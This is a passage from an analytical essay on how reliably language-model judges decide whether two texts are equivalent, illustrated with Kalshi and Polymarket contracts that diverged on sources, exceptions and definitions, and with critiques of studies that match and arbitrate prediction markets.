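Two texts are operationally equivalent when they have the same yes-region, so operational equivalence follows the rules of equality. Every text is equivalent to itself, the order of the two texts makes no difference, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Anyone can use these rules to test a judge without an answer key, because a set of verdicts that breaks one of them must contain an error. Following the rules is weaker evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that always answered "same" would never break them, and one that nearly always answered "different", as some models in *EquiBench* (2025) do on certain kinds of code, would rarely break them.

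Models almost always recognise a text as equivalent to itself. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 3 failures in 2,312 pairs when models that are now old were asked whether mathematical statements entailed themselves. In one failure, the model noted that the two statements were identical but concluded that neither followed from the other.

When a model is asked the same question twice, its similarity scores change more than its same-or-different verdicts. In the experiment by Aksoy and colleagues, the single-sentence documents had no surrounding text, so each model scored many identical inputs twice. Depending on the model, the two scores matched exactly in 19% to 70% of cases and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. The models ran at their default temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are. Byun and colleagues set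 the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness, and repeated 180 same-or-different questions. None of the verdicts changed, which is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 1.7%.

A model can change its verdict when a question is repeated, even at a temperature of 0. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often models flipped their verdicts on the quality of answers when asked again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

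Byun and colleagues also swapped the order of the two hypotheses in each of the 180 pairs, which changed five verdicts (3%). On the edited pairs, swapping changed 5.6% of verdicts with each of the three prompts. The affected pairs mostly differed between prompts, so there was no fixed set of difficult pairs to set aside for human review. A simple precaution is to ask in both orders and treat a disagreement as "unsure".

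In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the two sentences in each of 1,725 pairs from the Microsoft paraphrase corpus were semantically equivalent, then asked again with the sentences swapped. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. These figures don't show how many individual verdicts changed, because a new error on one pair can cancel out a correction on another.

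Order matters far more when models judge which of two texts is better than when they judge whether the texts mean the same thing. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 11 models compared research proposals in both orders. Ten were consistent in 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons, and GPT-4o in 45%. One likely reason is that swapping the texts changes the correct answer to "which is better?", so a habit of favouring the first text produces contradictions, whereas the correct answer to "are they the same?" doesn't change. Order effects in quality judgments are therefore weak evidence about equivalence judgments.

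Tests of this kind also have to separate the effect being studied from ordinary noise. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) did this for reworded instructions. They gave 25 judges each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one, and subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between different ones. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, most of all when the judge rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. None of the tasks was about equivalence, but the same design would work with swapped texts in place of reworded instructions.

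Chaining is the least studied of these properties, although systems that sort texts into groups depend on it. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, a model compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group. This saves many comparisons but assumes that two answers matching the same representative also match each other.

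The only observation on specifications comes from prediction markets. Gebele and Matthes report 1,501 groups of equivalent markets in which every market matches all the others. This pattern would appear if the judge were perfectly consistent, so that whenever it matched A with B and B with C, it also matched A with C. It would also appear if a grouping step filled in missing matches, so it is weak evidence about the judge.

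Other studies have tested chaining on comparisons that rank texts. Chaining fails there when the judgments form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The task closest to comparing specifications is in *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026), where models judged which of two software licences was more permissive. About 1% of the 129,766 possible trios of licences formed a cycle, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. When models chose between long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for judgments of summaries, with the failures concentrated in a few documents.

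These rates may not carry over to equivalence. Licences that are far apart in permissiveness are easy to rank, whereas a chain of "same" verdicts can consist entirely of close calls, like the refund rules that differ by one day. Still, if a judge matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, unless B is vague enough to match A on one reading and C on another. *TransClean* (2025) uses such inconsistencies to find false matches among database records. The same check would work on specifications and would require one extra comparison per trio.

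## Why nearly identical questions resolve differently

An event contract is a bet in the form of a tradable share. A "yes" share normally pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse. If a yes share trades at 30 cents, traders read that as about a 30% chance that the event will happen. The two biggest prediction markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, whose global site runs on a blockchain and is outside that regulation. They often list what looks like the same question.

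These contracts offer a check on equivalence that the sentence pairs in paraphrase benchmarks lack, because each platform must announce a verdict and pay out on it. But the check covers only the case that happened.

Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that a prediction market's payout depends on its resolution rules, including their named sources, end dates, edge cases and later clarifications, rather than on the headline question. Gebele and Matthes list three ways these rules differ between platforms: the reference source, the time window and the exceptions. Disputes since 2025 suggest two more: how a key word is defined and who applies the rules.

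### Sources and deadlines

Kalshi's contract on New York's highest temperature uses readings from the weather station in Central Park. Polymarket's uses readings from LaGuardia Airport, which often differ. If Central Park reaches 84°F and LaGuardia 86°F, "above 85°F" resolves to no on Kalshi and yes on Polymarket. Gebele and Matthes' matching system and the person checking its work both missed the difference. The researchers found it when they compared the stated criteria of matched contracts and, where they could, the real outcomes.

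Two contracts that name the same source can resolve differently if the source revises its figures. *Mantic Monday* (2026), a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Kalshi contract on the audience for the 2025 Oscars that would settle when a major news outlet published the number. The *New York Times* published a preliminary figure within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi stuck with the first figure. A contract that settled on the final figure could have paid the other side.

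Polymarket ran a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, with rules that relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the contract settled, the map changed to falsely show the town as captured. Polymarket paid out on yes, and the institute later called the edit "unapproved". So a contract about the map can resolve differently from a contract about the town, even though the two would nearly always agree.

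Nearly identical questions about whether something happened by a deadline can resolve differently because an event can have several dates. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company Strategy sold Bitcoin before the deadline of a Polymarket contract but disclosed the sale after it. Polymarket resolved the contract as "no", and traders sued. If the company announces only sales it has already made, a "yes" on a contract about a sale *announced* by the deadline implies a "yes" on a contract about a sale *made* by the deadline, but not the reverse.

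However, most timing disputes provide no evidence about equivalence, because two operationally equivalent contracts can pay out on different days. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes by the body that rules on disputed Polymarket answers. In 54% of them, the voters decided that it was too early to answer, and the disputed answer might have become correct later.

### Exceptions: the Khamenei contracts

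In January 2026 Kalshi listed a contract on Iran's leader titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Polymarket had similar contracts with various deadlines. US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February.

The rules of one Polymarket contract covered Khamenei resigning, being detained, or otherwise losing his position. Death plainly fits, and *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that the market resolved to yes. A contract on whether Khamenei was "out" by 28 February took longer. On 3 March, traders were still arguing about the timeline of the attack, with more than $115 million wagered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026).

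Kalshi's rules included an exception that if Khamenei left office "solely because they have died", Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before the death. The company explained that US-regulated exchanges may not list contracts that settle directly on someone's death. The price before the first strike was about 2%, so a yes share bought earlier paid about 2 cents.

Kalshi made the settlement harder to predict by issuing two clarifications on the day. O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi’s Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem*, explains that the first appeared to set the payout at the last price before "confirmed reports" of the death. Rumours were already circulating, and Kalshi had posted that the odds had reached 68%. Settling at a price like that would have largely paid people for predicting Khamenei's death, which the exception was supposed to prevent. The second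 clarification returned to the price before the death. Kalshi also gave refunds that nobody could have predicted from the rules. It reimbursed everyone who had bought after the strikes began, along with all fees, and lost $2.2 million.

The newsletter article put the sum traded on Kalshi at about $50 million, while DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* gives $21.7 million. DeFi Rate also reports that Kalshi filed an amendment on 2 March to write its treatment of deaths into its general rulebook. After such a change, a judge comparing only the rules of individual contracts might not see the exception.

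The case also shows that a contract can resolve to something other than "yes" or "no". A contract's rules are better described as a function from possible cases to payouts between $0 and $1, and two contracts are operationally equivalent only if their payouts match in every case. Payouts between the two extremes are rare. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found that only 0.4% of 802,863 settled Polymarket contracts ended in a 50–50 split, a cancellation or some other unusual settlement. But a judge that compares only the conditions for "yes" will miss differences in these outcomes.

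### Key words: did Cardi B perform?

The rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, she danced and mouthed lyrics among other celebrities but had no microphone. Cohen (2026) reports in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* that traders had wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market "Who will perform at the Big Game?" and more than $10 million on a Polymarket contract. The Kalshi total seems to cover every performer people could bet on, so the amount bet on Cardi B alone was probably smaller.

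Polymarket's rules, quoted in the newsletter article *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026), required that Cardi B "performs live and in person" during the show, but they didn't define "performs". The evidence was to be footage of the show and a consensus of credible reporting.

Kalshi's rules defined "performed" in two conflicting ways. A performer had to appear on stage or in the broadcast and perform, "including dancing, singing, DJ-ing". A later list of things that did not count as a performance included dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. One trader argued that this list defined only the noun "performance". Bad Bunny had clearly given a performance, so on this reading a guest who danced in it had "performed".

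Kalshi decided the situation was ambiguous and invoked its Rule 6.3(c), which let it settle at the last price before it paused trading. Yes holders got 26 cents a share and no holders 74 cents. On Polymarket, someone proposed a yes resolution and others disputed it, but the platform ultimately decided that she had performed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Yes holders there got $1 a share for the same bet. A yes holder on Kalshi complained to the federal regulator, seeking $3,700.

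A careful reader could have anticipated part of this. Kalshi's rules excluded guests who only dance, and Polymarket's had no similar exclusion, so a silent dancer was an obvious edge case. But that reader would probably have expected Kalshi to pay either $1 or nothing.

Defining a term more carefully can shift the dispute to a word in the definition. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026 US forces bombed the country and captured its president, and Washington announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket still settled on "no" because the US did not seem to be trying to take control of territory. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* describes a disagreement among traders later in 2026 over whether a US–Iran agreement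 was a permanent peace deal. The rules excluded temporary agreements. Officials had spoken of a permanent end to military operations, but nobody had signed a final document and parts of the arrangement were temporary.

### Who applies the rules

At Kalshi, staff check the outcome against the sources named in the rules, and an Outcome Review Committee handles unclear cases. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, it stands. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA.

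UMA voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to vote. Usually that means voting for the correct answer, but it can also mean following an earlier ruling or a hint from Polymarket. In 2025 traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The voters had already ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit, but news organisations then began to describe Zelenskyy's clothes as a suit. According to *Mantic Monday*, the vote swung back and forth before settling on no.

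In March 2025 the process failed more seriously, on a contract with about $7 million in trading over whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Liu and colleagues note that no qualifying agreement existed, yet the contract resolved to yes. According to *Mantic Monday*, traders holding yes pushed for a decision while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended no with two minutes left, saw that the vote was going the other way, and changed the recommendation to yes.

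Polymarket can also clarify a contract's rules after trading starts. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications in a dataset of 185,550 contract questions, so fewer than 1% of the questions received one. Most clarifications came before anyone had proposed an answer. A judge that compared two contracts when they opened would need to compare them again if either is clarified.

The earlier definition of equivalence for vague texts assumes that one interpreter reads both, but Kalshi and Polymarket use different interpreters. Even if Polymarket copied a Kalshi contract word for word, the two contracts could pay out differently.

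### Differences in the text and differences in interpretation

A perfect reader comparing two sets of rules could catch some of these divergences before the event, but others came from decisions nobody had made yet. The table separates the two kinds. Its last two rows each concern a single Polymarket contract, so there was no second text to compare.

| Case | What the texts showed in advance | What somebody had to decide later |
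|---|---|---|
| New York temperature | Different weather stations | Nothing |
| Khamenei | Kalshi's exception for death | Which price counted, and whether to give refunds |
| Cardi B | Kalshi's exclusion of guests who only dance | Whether that exclusion overrode the line that included dancing |
| Strategy's Bitcoin sale | (One contract) | Whether a sale disclosed after the deadline counted |
| Ukraine mineral deal | (One contract) | Whether an agreement existed yet |

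For a pair of contracts, let d be the probability that a case arises in which the texts require different payouts. Let q be the probability that the platforms rule differently if no such case arises. The chance that the contracts pay differently is then about

d + (1 − d)q.

For the temperature pair, d could be large on any day when the forecast is close to a threshold, and q is close to zero because both platforms read a number off an instrument. For the Khamenei pair, d was roughly the chance that he would die in office before the deadline. A perfect reader can find every case that contributes to d but needs a forecast to say how likely those cases are. The reader can only estimate q, because it depends on how people will treat a situation that the rules do not settle.

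Dispute records give a rough idea of q. Mahrous and Di Pietro found formal disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket contracts, or 0.31%. This rate is a poor substitute for q because many disputes are only about timing, and platforms can diverge without a formal dispute. But the disputed contracts accounted for 8.6% of the money traded across all the contracts, nearly 28 times their share by number. Big contracts attract more scrutiny, and disputes can generate trading, so the causation probably runs both ways. Anyone who matches contracts to trade large sums can still expect far more interpretive trouble than 0.31% suggests.

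The risk of a dispute also depends on the source that settles the contract. The dispute rate was 0.08% for automated price feeds, 0.15% for sports officials, and 1.01% for contracts with no identifiable source. It was 3.79% for entertainment sources such as box-office trackers, although that figure is based on only 18 disputes.

The odds of a dispute were 3.8 times as high for contracts with a clause about edge cases as for similar contracts without one. Mahrous and Di Pietro think people add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with at least one such clause, those that covered more edge cases had lower odds of a dispute. So a judge shouldn't assume a contract is safe just because it has a paragraph on exceptions.

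### Can models reproduce the rulings?

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 Polymarket contracts that had been disputed and then settled. They let the models search the web but told them to use only information from before the UMA decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with the final decision | Same answer all three times |
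|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four contracts separate the top three models, so their ranking means little. The time limit was an instruction in the prompt, and a model that didn't follow it could have read the outcome online. Agreeing with the voters' decision also doesn't show that a model was right, since a model that read the rules properly would have disagreed with them on the mineral deal.

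Repeating the question failed to expose many of the errors. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 249 of the 259 contracts but matched the decision on only 231. So it disagreed with the decision all three times on at least 18 contracts.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, looked at errors more closely. Three models, all well behind today's best, answered 1,189 settled Kalshi questions, most of which would have been uncontroversial. All three saw the same search results. A vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering no. Kota describes five types of error:

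- **Missing evidence.** The search results left out the fact that mattered, such as Glen Powell hosting *Saturday Night Live*.
- **Confusion about time.** The models had only old forecasts of the S&P 500, and took the lack of later data as evidence that the index had not passed the threshold.
- **Invention.** Asked whether "Star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album, one model looked for a contributor named Star, although the rules were about words in the lyrics.
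- **Shared bias.** All three models refused to conclude that a law had cut Medicaid by $800 billion, because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had passed.
- **Persuasion.** When the models debated, confident wrong answers sometimes won over a model that had been right. Accuracy after debate was only 76%.

Kota does not report how common each type was. Disagreement between the models was a useful warning sign. When all three agreed with high average confidence, they were right on 97.9% of those questions, which made up 47% of the set. When they split two to one, accuracy was 57.8%.

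### Can models foresee disputes?

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell from the rules and dates alone which contracts people would dispute, using 549 disputed and 549 undisputed contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% accuracy. It flagged 34% of the disputed contracts, and 63% of all the contracts it flagged were disputed. These figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the undisputed contracts. If one contract in 320 were disputed, as in Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, only about one in 190 of the contracts it flagged would be disputed.

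GPT-4o scored 40% on 1,098 contracts, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck. Something in the rules must therefore be related to disputes, and GPT-4o was interpreting it the wrong way round. It may have taken detailed exceptions as a sign of safety when they often mark a risky contract, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

Mahrous and Di Pietro got better results by training a statistical model on past disputes, using each contract's topic, wording, source and other details. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. Checking the 5% of contracts it ranked riskiest would catch 27% of disputes, but only about 1.7% of the contracts checked would be disputed. The model is good enough for deciding which contracts a person should read first, but far too imprecise to identify individual disputes.

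### Judging a pair in advance

The 90% agreement on disputed contracts is weak evidence of how well a model can judge a pair before the event, because the models in that test knew what had happened and which point people were arguing about. A judge comparing two new contracts has to think of the problem case itself. But it doesn't need to find out what happened, so missing search results would not mislead it. Of Kota's error types, the misreading of "Star" is the most relevant, because a judge that misunderstands one contract's criterion will compare the wrong things.

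Suppose a judge thought of the right case and could predict each platform's ruling on it with 90% accuracy. If its errors on the two platforms were independent, it would correctly say whether the rulings matched 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The real figure could be higher or lower, since a model may make the same mistake on both contracts. Wen and colleagues tested only Polymarket's disputes, and Kalshi's staff may be easier or harder to predict than UMA's voters.

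A single verdict of "same" or "different" hides the distinction between d and q. A more useful judge would compare the sources, deadlines, exceptions and definitions one by one, and name any case in which the texts require different payouts. It would then separately estimate the risk that the platforms interpret matching rules differently, starting from the dispute rate for that kind of source and raising the estimate for heavily traded contracts. For the New York temperature pair, it would answer "different". For two contracts on whether a singer "performs", neither of which defines the word, it would answer "same text, but the platforms may disagree about a guest who only dances".

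## Matching forecasting questions across prediction markets

A careful reader can compare two given contracts, but prediction markets list too many for anyone to compare every pair. In January 2026, Gebele and Matthes published a system that uses language models to find matching events. They collected 102,275 events, each a question with its possible outcomes, from ten platforms up to August 2025. Those events form about 5 billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated.

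### From five billion pairs to a few thousand

The system narrows the field in four stages, so that the model reads closely only the pairs most likely to match.

1. **Filters.** A language model assigns each event to one of 20 categories, such as "Elections & Politics" or "Digital Assets". The system keeps pairs that share a category, come from different platforms and were open at overlapping times. This typically leaves about 10,000 candidates per event.
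2. **Embedding search.** An OpenAI model turns each event's title, description, outcomes and available resolution details into a list of 3,072 numbers. The system keeps the 20 nearest candidates for each event, or between 1 and 2 million distinct pairs in total.
3. **Plausibility check.** A language model reads an event alongside its candidates and lists those that look equivalent to it or narrower than it.
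4. **Structured comparison.** The model compares the yes-cases of each surviving pair. It answers 1 or 0 and gives a reason of two to five words.

The matching produced 1,501 groups of equivalent markets, connected by 6,709 links, and 1,645 groups of subset-related markets, connected by 6,421 links. About 6% of events had some link to another platform. About 8% of Polymarket's markets had an equivalent on another platform, compared with 2% of Kalshi's. Even the most heavily traded matches typically differed in price by 2% to 4% after trading costs.

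### What the prompts count as equivalent

The plausibility prompt defines equivalent markets as ones that "resolve identically in every possible case", which is operational equivalence. But the structured comparison determines the final verdict, and its prompt requires only the same result "in all realistic scenarios". That prompt instructs the model to give pairs the benefit of the doubt when details are missing, and to ignore contrived edge cases and "alternate but standard data sources".

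That last instruction may explain the one false match Gebele and Matthes report, the New York temperature pair. Central Park and LaGuardia are both standard weather stations, so following the prompt could lead a model to accept the pair.

The prompt also says to accept a pair when only one text covers edge cases, unless the omission makes a realistic and important difference. For the Khamenei contracts, a good judge would probably have seen that an 86-year-old leader might die in office. For the Cardi B contracts, the judge would have had to think of the possibility that a guest might dance without singing.

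Gebele and Matthes's main example of a subset pair also depends on the looser standard. In the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's contract on Trump settled when the major news networks called the race, and Kalshi's settled when the winner was inaugurated. They treat Kalshi's yes-cases as a strict subset of Polymarket's. But they concede in a footnote that the networks could call the race against a candidate who then takes office. Kalshi's contract would then resolve to yes and Polymarket's to no, so neither set of yes-cases contains the other.

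The model's input may not have included much of the rules either. The run used roughly 200 million tokens (word fragments), or about 2,000 per event. The plausibility check alone requires 21 descriptions per event, so the average description can't have been much longer than 100 tokens, or about 75 words. A full set of resolution rules, including exceptions and definitions, is often longer.

The prompt also lets a yes-or-no question about one candidate match a "who will win?" question that lists the candidate. This is reasonable for finding events that overlap, but someone still has to pair the individual contracts, and that step can fail. *Cross venue prediction market measurement*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, reports 82 attempts to map political contracts between platforms with a language model. All of them failed because the platforms had divided the questions at different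 levels of detail.

### What the validation measured

Gebele and Matthes checked the system on two samples of 1,000 pairs, with one person labelling each sample. The first sample had roughly the natural mix of candidates, so nearly all of its pairs were unrelated. The person and the system agreed almost perfectly on this sample. But a program that always answered "unrelated" would also agree with the person about 99% of the time, because by the system's own counts only about 6 to 13 in every 1,000 retrieved pairs are linked.

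A sample of 1,000 is also too small to rule out an error rate that would matter at this scale. Even if a random sample of that size contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Across a million retrieved pairs, that would be 3,000 errors, compared with the 13,130 links the system reported.

The second sample came from the verification stage, where the decisions are harder. Here the researchers report agreement as a kappa of 0.94. Kappa is

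κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pairs on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The program that always answers "unrelated" would score zero on kappa, because all of its agreement is what chance predicts. If half the pairs in the second sample were related, a kappa of 0.94 would mean agreement on 97% of them, or about 30 disagreements.

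Only one person labelled the sample, so the other rater was presumably the system, and the figure measures how well the system agrees with that person. It doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first, and it can't reveal errors that the person and the system share, such as the one on the temperature pair.

#### Two percent of what?

The paper states that the verification stage "reduces the false-positive rate to below 2%" but doesn't say what the rate is a share of. The denominator could be any of three quantities, and the figure would mean something very different with each.

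| Share of | What a rate of 2% would mean |
|---|---|
| Retrieved pairs that don't match | At least 20,000 false matches |
| Non-matching pairs that pass the plausibility check | Depends on how many of the pairs that pass are real matches |
| Pairs the system accepts | About 260 false links among 13,130 |

The first row can't describe the system, because 20,000 is more than the total number of links it reported. The true rate under that definition must be well below 2%. Under the second definition, precision would be about 98% if half the pairs reaching the final comparison were real matches, but about 85% if only a tenth were. The third is the most natural reading of "reduces" and would put precision at 98% or better. It is also the most favorable to the system, so anyone planning to rely on the matches would want to see the counts behind it.

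#### Recall without a full search

Gebele and Matthes report that more than 99.9% of verified relations linked an event to one of its 20 nearest neighbours. If they had verified only pairs from the top 20, the figure would have to be 100%. They must have either looked further down the list for some events or inferred some links from chains of matches, but they do not say which.

An appendix gives more persuasive evidence, reporting that fewer than one in 1,000 verified relations ranked below 16th. If many matches lay just beyond the cut-off, more should have appeared at ranks 17 to 20. This doesn't rule out matches worded so differently that they rank in the hundreds.

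The reported figure of 100% of validated relations preserved by the filters has the same problem, because a pair that the category filter separated would never have reached the person labelling the sample. The categories overlap enough for this to happen. For example, a market on a cryptocurrency bill could be filed under "Governance & Policy" on one platform and "Digital Assets" on another.

Gebele and Matthes report that most of the remaining errors are missed matches caused by stale markets, very specific rules or unstated limits on scope, but they don't give a miss rate. The system's overall recall is therefore unknown, and the true share of events with a match on another platform could be higher than 6%. Recall could be measured by having people search the other platforms for matches to a few hundred randomly chosen events, then counting how many of those matches the system also found.

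#### Checking against outcomes

When the researchers compared criteria and outcomes, the temperature pair was the only exception they found. But they don't report how many pairs had outcomes to compare, so nobody can calculate an error rate from this.

In any case, matching outcomes would be weak evidence that two contracts mean the same thing. *Cross venue prediction market measurement* describes 462,285 settled Polymarket contracts, of which 37.3% resolved to yes. Two of them picked at random would have the same outcome about 53% of the time (0.373² + 0.627²), and two that differ only in an edge case would agree far more often. If 100 matched pairs each had a 2% chance of paying out differently, all 100 would still agree about one time in eight.

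#### Stronger checks

Later studies have used more careful designs. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether news sentences citing betting odds had been matched to the right market. Two people each coded all 303 items in a sample without seeing the model's labels. The model's precision was 97.6% against one person's labels and 96.2% against the other's. The sample contained only items the model had flagged, so it could measure precision but not recall. The paper estimates the recall of the search separately on a small set of hand-built pairs.

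*Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) compares how Polymarket and Kalshi settle events. It fixes the order of its results, reporting the number of candidate pairs lost at each step, the sorting of pairs into three tiers and the agreement between reviewers before any numerical comparison of the platforms, so readers know how good the matches are before seeing what they imply.

### Listing the possible outcomes

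In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched Polymarket for pairs of related markets, where the outcome of one constrains the outcome of the other, such as who wins Georgia and by what margin. They gave a language model the questions from both markets and asked it to list every combination of true and false answers that could occur, rather than to judge directly whether the markets were related.

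Suppose one market has n possible outcomes and the other has m. The markets are dependent if any of the n × m combinations is impossible, and independent otherwise. A program then looked for a group of outcomes in one market that contains the true outcome exactly when a group in the other market does. For example, "a Democrat wins Georgia" is true exactly when one of the Democratic winning margins is true. Checking for this operational equivalence between groups of outcomes can match markets that divide an event differently.

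The method also makes some errors easy to detect, because exactly one outcome in each market can be true and a program can reject any list that breaks this rule. Saguillo and colleagues first tested the model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 128 single markets about the 2024 US elections. They knew the right answer for each, since a market with n outcomes has exactly n valid combinations. The model returned a usable list for 124 markets, and 101 of those (81%) were correct. This test only required listing the outcomes of one market, which is easier than comparing two.

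The model did poorly with long lists of outcomes, so the researchers cut each market to its four most traded outcomes plus an "other" category. They then ran every pair of election markets through the model.

| Stage | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Pairs given to the model | 46,360 |
| No usable list, or one that failed the checks | 4,727 |
| Classified as independent | 40,057 |
| Classified as dependent | 1,576 |
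| Dependent pairs that passed the program's test | 374 |
| Confirmed by hand | 13 |

Only 13 of the 374 pairs that passed the program's test were right, a precision of 3.5%. Most of the others either had a weaker connection, such as who wins a swing state and who wins the presidency, or appeared because the model confused the popular vote with the electoral vote or the Senate with the House.

Yet if those 13 were the only true matches, the false-positive rate over all pairs was 0.8% (361 of 46,347), below the 2% ceiling that Gebele and Matthes report. True matches were so rare that even this low rate produced 28 false matches for every true one.

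Even the hand-confirmed list has a doubtful entry, which pairs the winner of New York in 2024 with whether the state would "move right." New York voted Democratic in 2020, so a Republican win would have been a move to the right, but the state could also move right and stay Democratic, as it did. On the ordinary meaning of "move right," a Republican win is therefore a subset of the second outcome, and the pair fails the researchers' definition.

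The search probably missed some matches as well. The list of markets that confused the model includes one on the winning margin in Iowa. Polymarket presumably also had a market on the winner there, since it had them even for safe states such as Montana and North Dakota. Those two Iowa markets should have matched, as Georgia's did, but no Iowa pair is among the 13. Nobody checked the 40,057 pairs that the model labeled independent, so there is no estimate of how many other matches it missed.

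Outside the main election group, the model flagged only one of 2,267 pairs. Both markets in that pair were about the number of named storms in a season. One had an outcome for fewer than 16 storms and the other for more than 14, so a season with exactly 15 would satisfy both. The researchers correctly rejected the pair because no grouping of one market's outcomes matches a grouping of the other's.

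A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the prompt includes only the questions, not their resolution rules, so two questions with identical wording but different resolution sources would look equivalent to any model.

### Links tested against price movements

Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025), in *Semantic Trading*, set a looser target than equivalence. Their system sorts Polymarket questions into topic groups of about ten and asks a language model to find pairs likely to resolve the same way or in opposite ways. They compared its predictions with the outcomes of markets from April to July 2025, running the system 30 times for each month. Average accuracy was 62% in April, 61% in May, 73% in June and 51% in July. If these markets resolved to yes about as often as Polymarket contracts in general, always answering "same" for random pairs would score about 53%.

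Many of the proposed links are forecasts about cause and effect. The model predicted that a question about a US tariff on EU alcohol and one about an EU tariff on the US would have the same outcome, reasoning that the EU would retaliate. That may be a good prediction, but a different event would resolve each question to yes.

In another example, the model gave 95% confidence that a market on Trump increasing tariffs on Canada and a market on him removing them would resolve in opposite ways. It reasoned that if one was "yes", the other had to be "no". That is correct, but both would be "no" if Trump left the tariffs alone. The model had assumed that because the two outcomes couldn't both happen, one of them had to.

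An October 2026 revision of the paper switches to Kalshi and tests the proposed links on 30.3 million trades. If two contracts are related, news about one should move the price of the other. Capponi and colleagues compared the correlation between price changes in linked contracts with that in matched control pairs, reversing the sign for contracts expected to move in opposite directions.

Over three-hour intervals in part of each month, the average correlation was 0.045 for linked pairs and −0.026 for controls. This difference is significant on its own (p = 0.003), but the researchers tried 1,344 combinations of settings, and none of those covering all eight months remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Ignoring direction, the correlations averaged 0.193 for linked pairs and 0.185 for controls, with no detectable difference between them. In the same three-hour test,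 the links the model rated strongest exceeded controls by 0.213, but that estimate uses only seven months of data.

#### Why correlated prices don't show equivalence

Even perfectly correlated prices would not make two contracts equivalent. The paper's examples include one Kalshi contract on whether the president will be impeached and another on whether he will be impeached *and* convicted by the Senate. Suppose traders always give an impeachment a 25% chance of ending in conviction. When the impeachment contract trades at 40 cents, the conviction contract trades at 10 cents. If news pushes the first to 60 cents, the second rises to 15 cents. Their price changes have a correlation of exactly 1, yet the contracts pay differently whenever the House impeaches a president and the Senate acquits him, as happened twice with Trump.

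Equivalent contracts can also have a low correlation. If one trades every minute and the other twice a day, the same news may move their prices in different three-hour intervals.

Comparing price levels is more informative. If prices were exact probabilities, two contracts A and B would satisfy

|price of A − price of B| ≤ probability that A and B pay differently.

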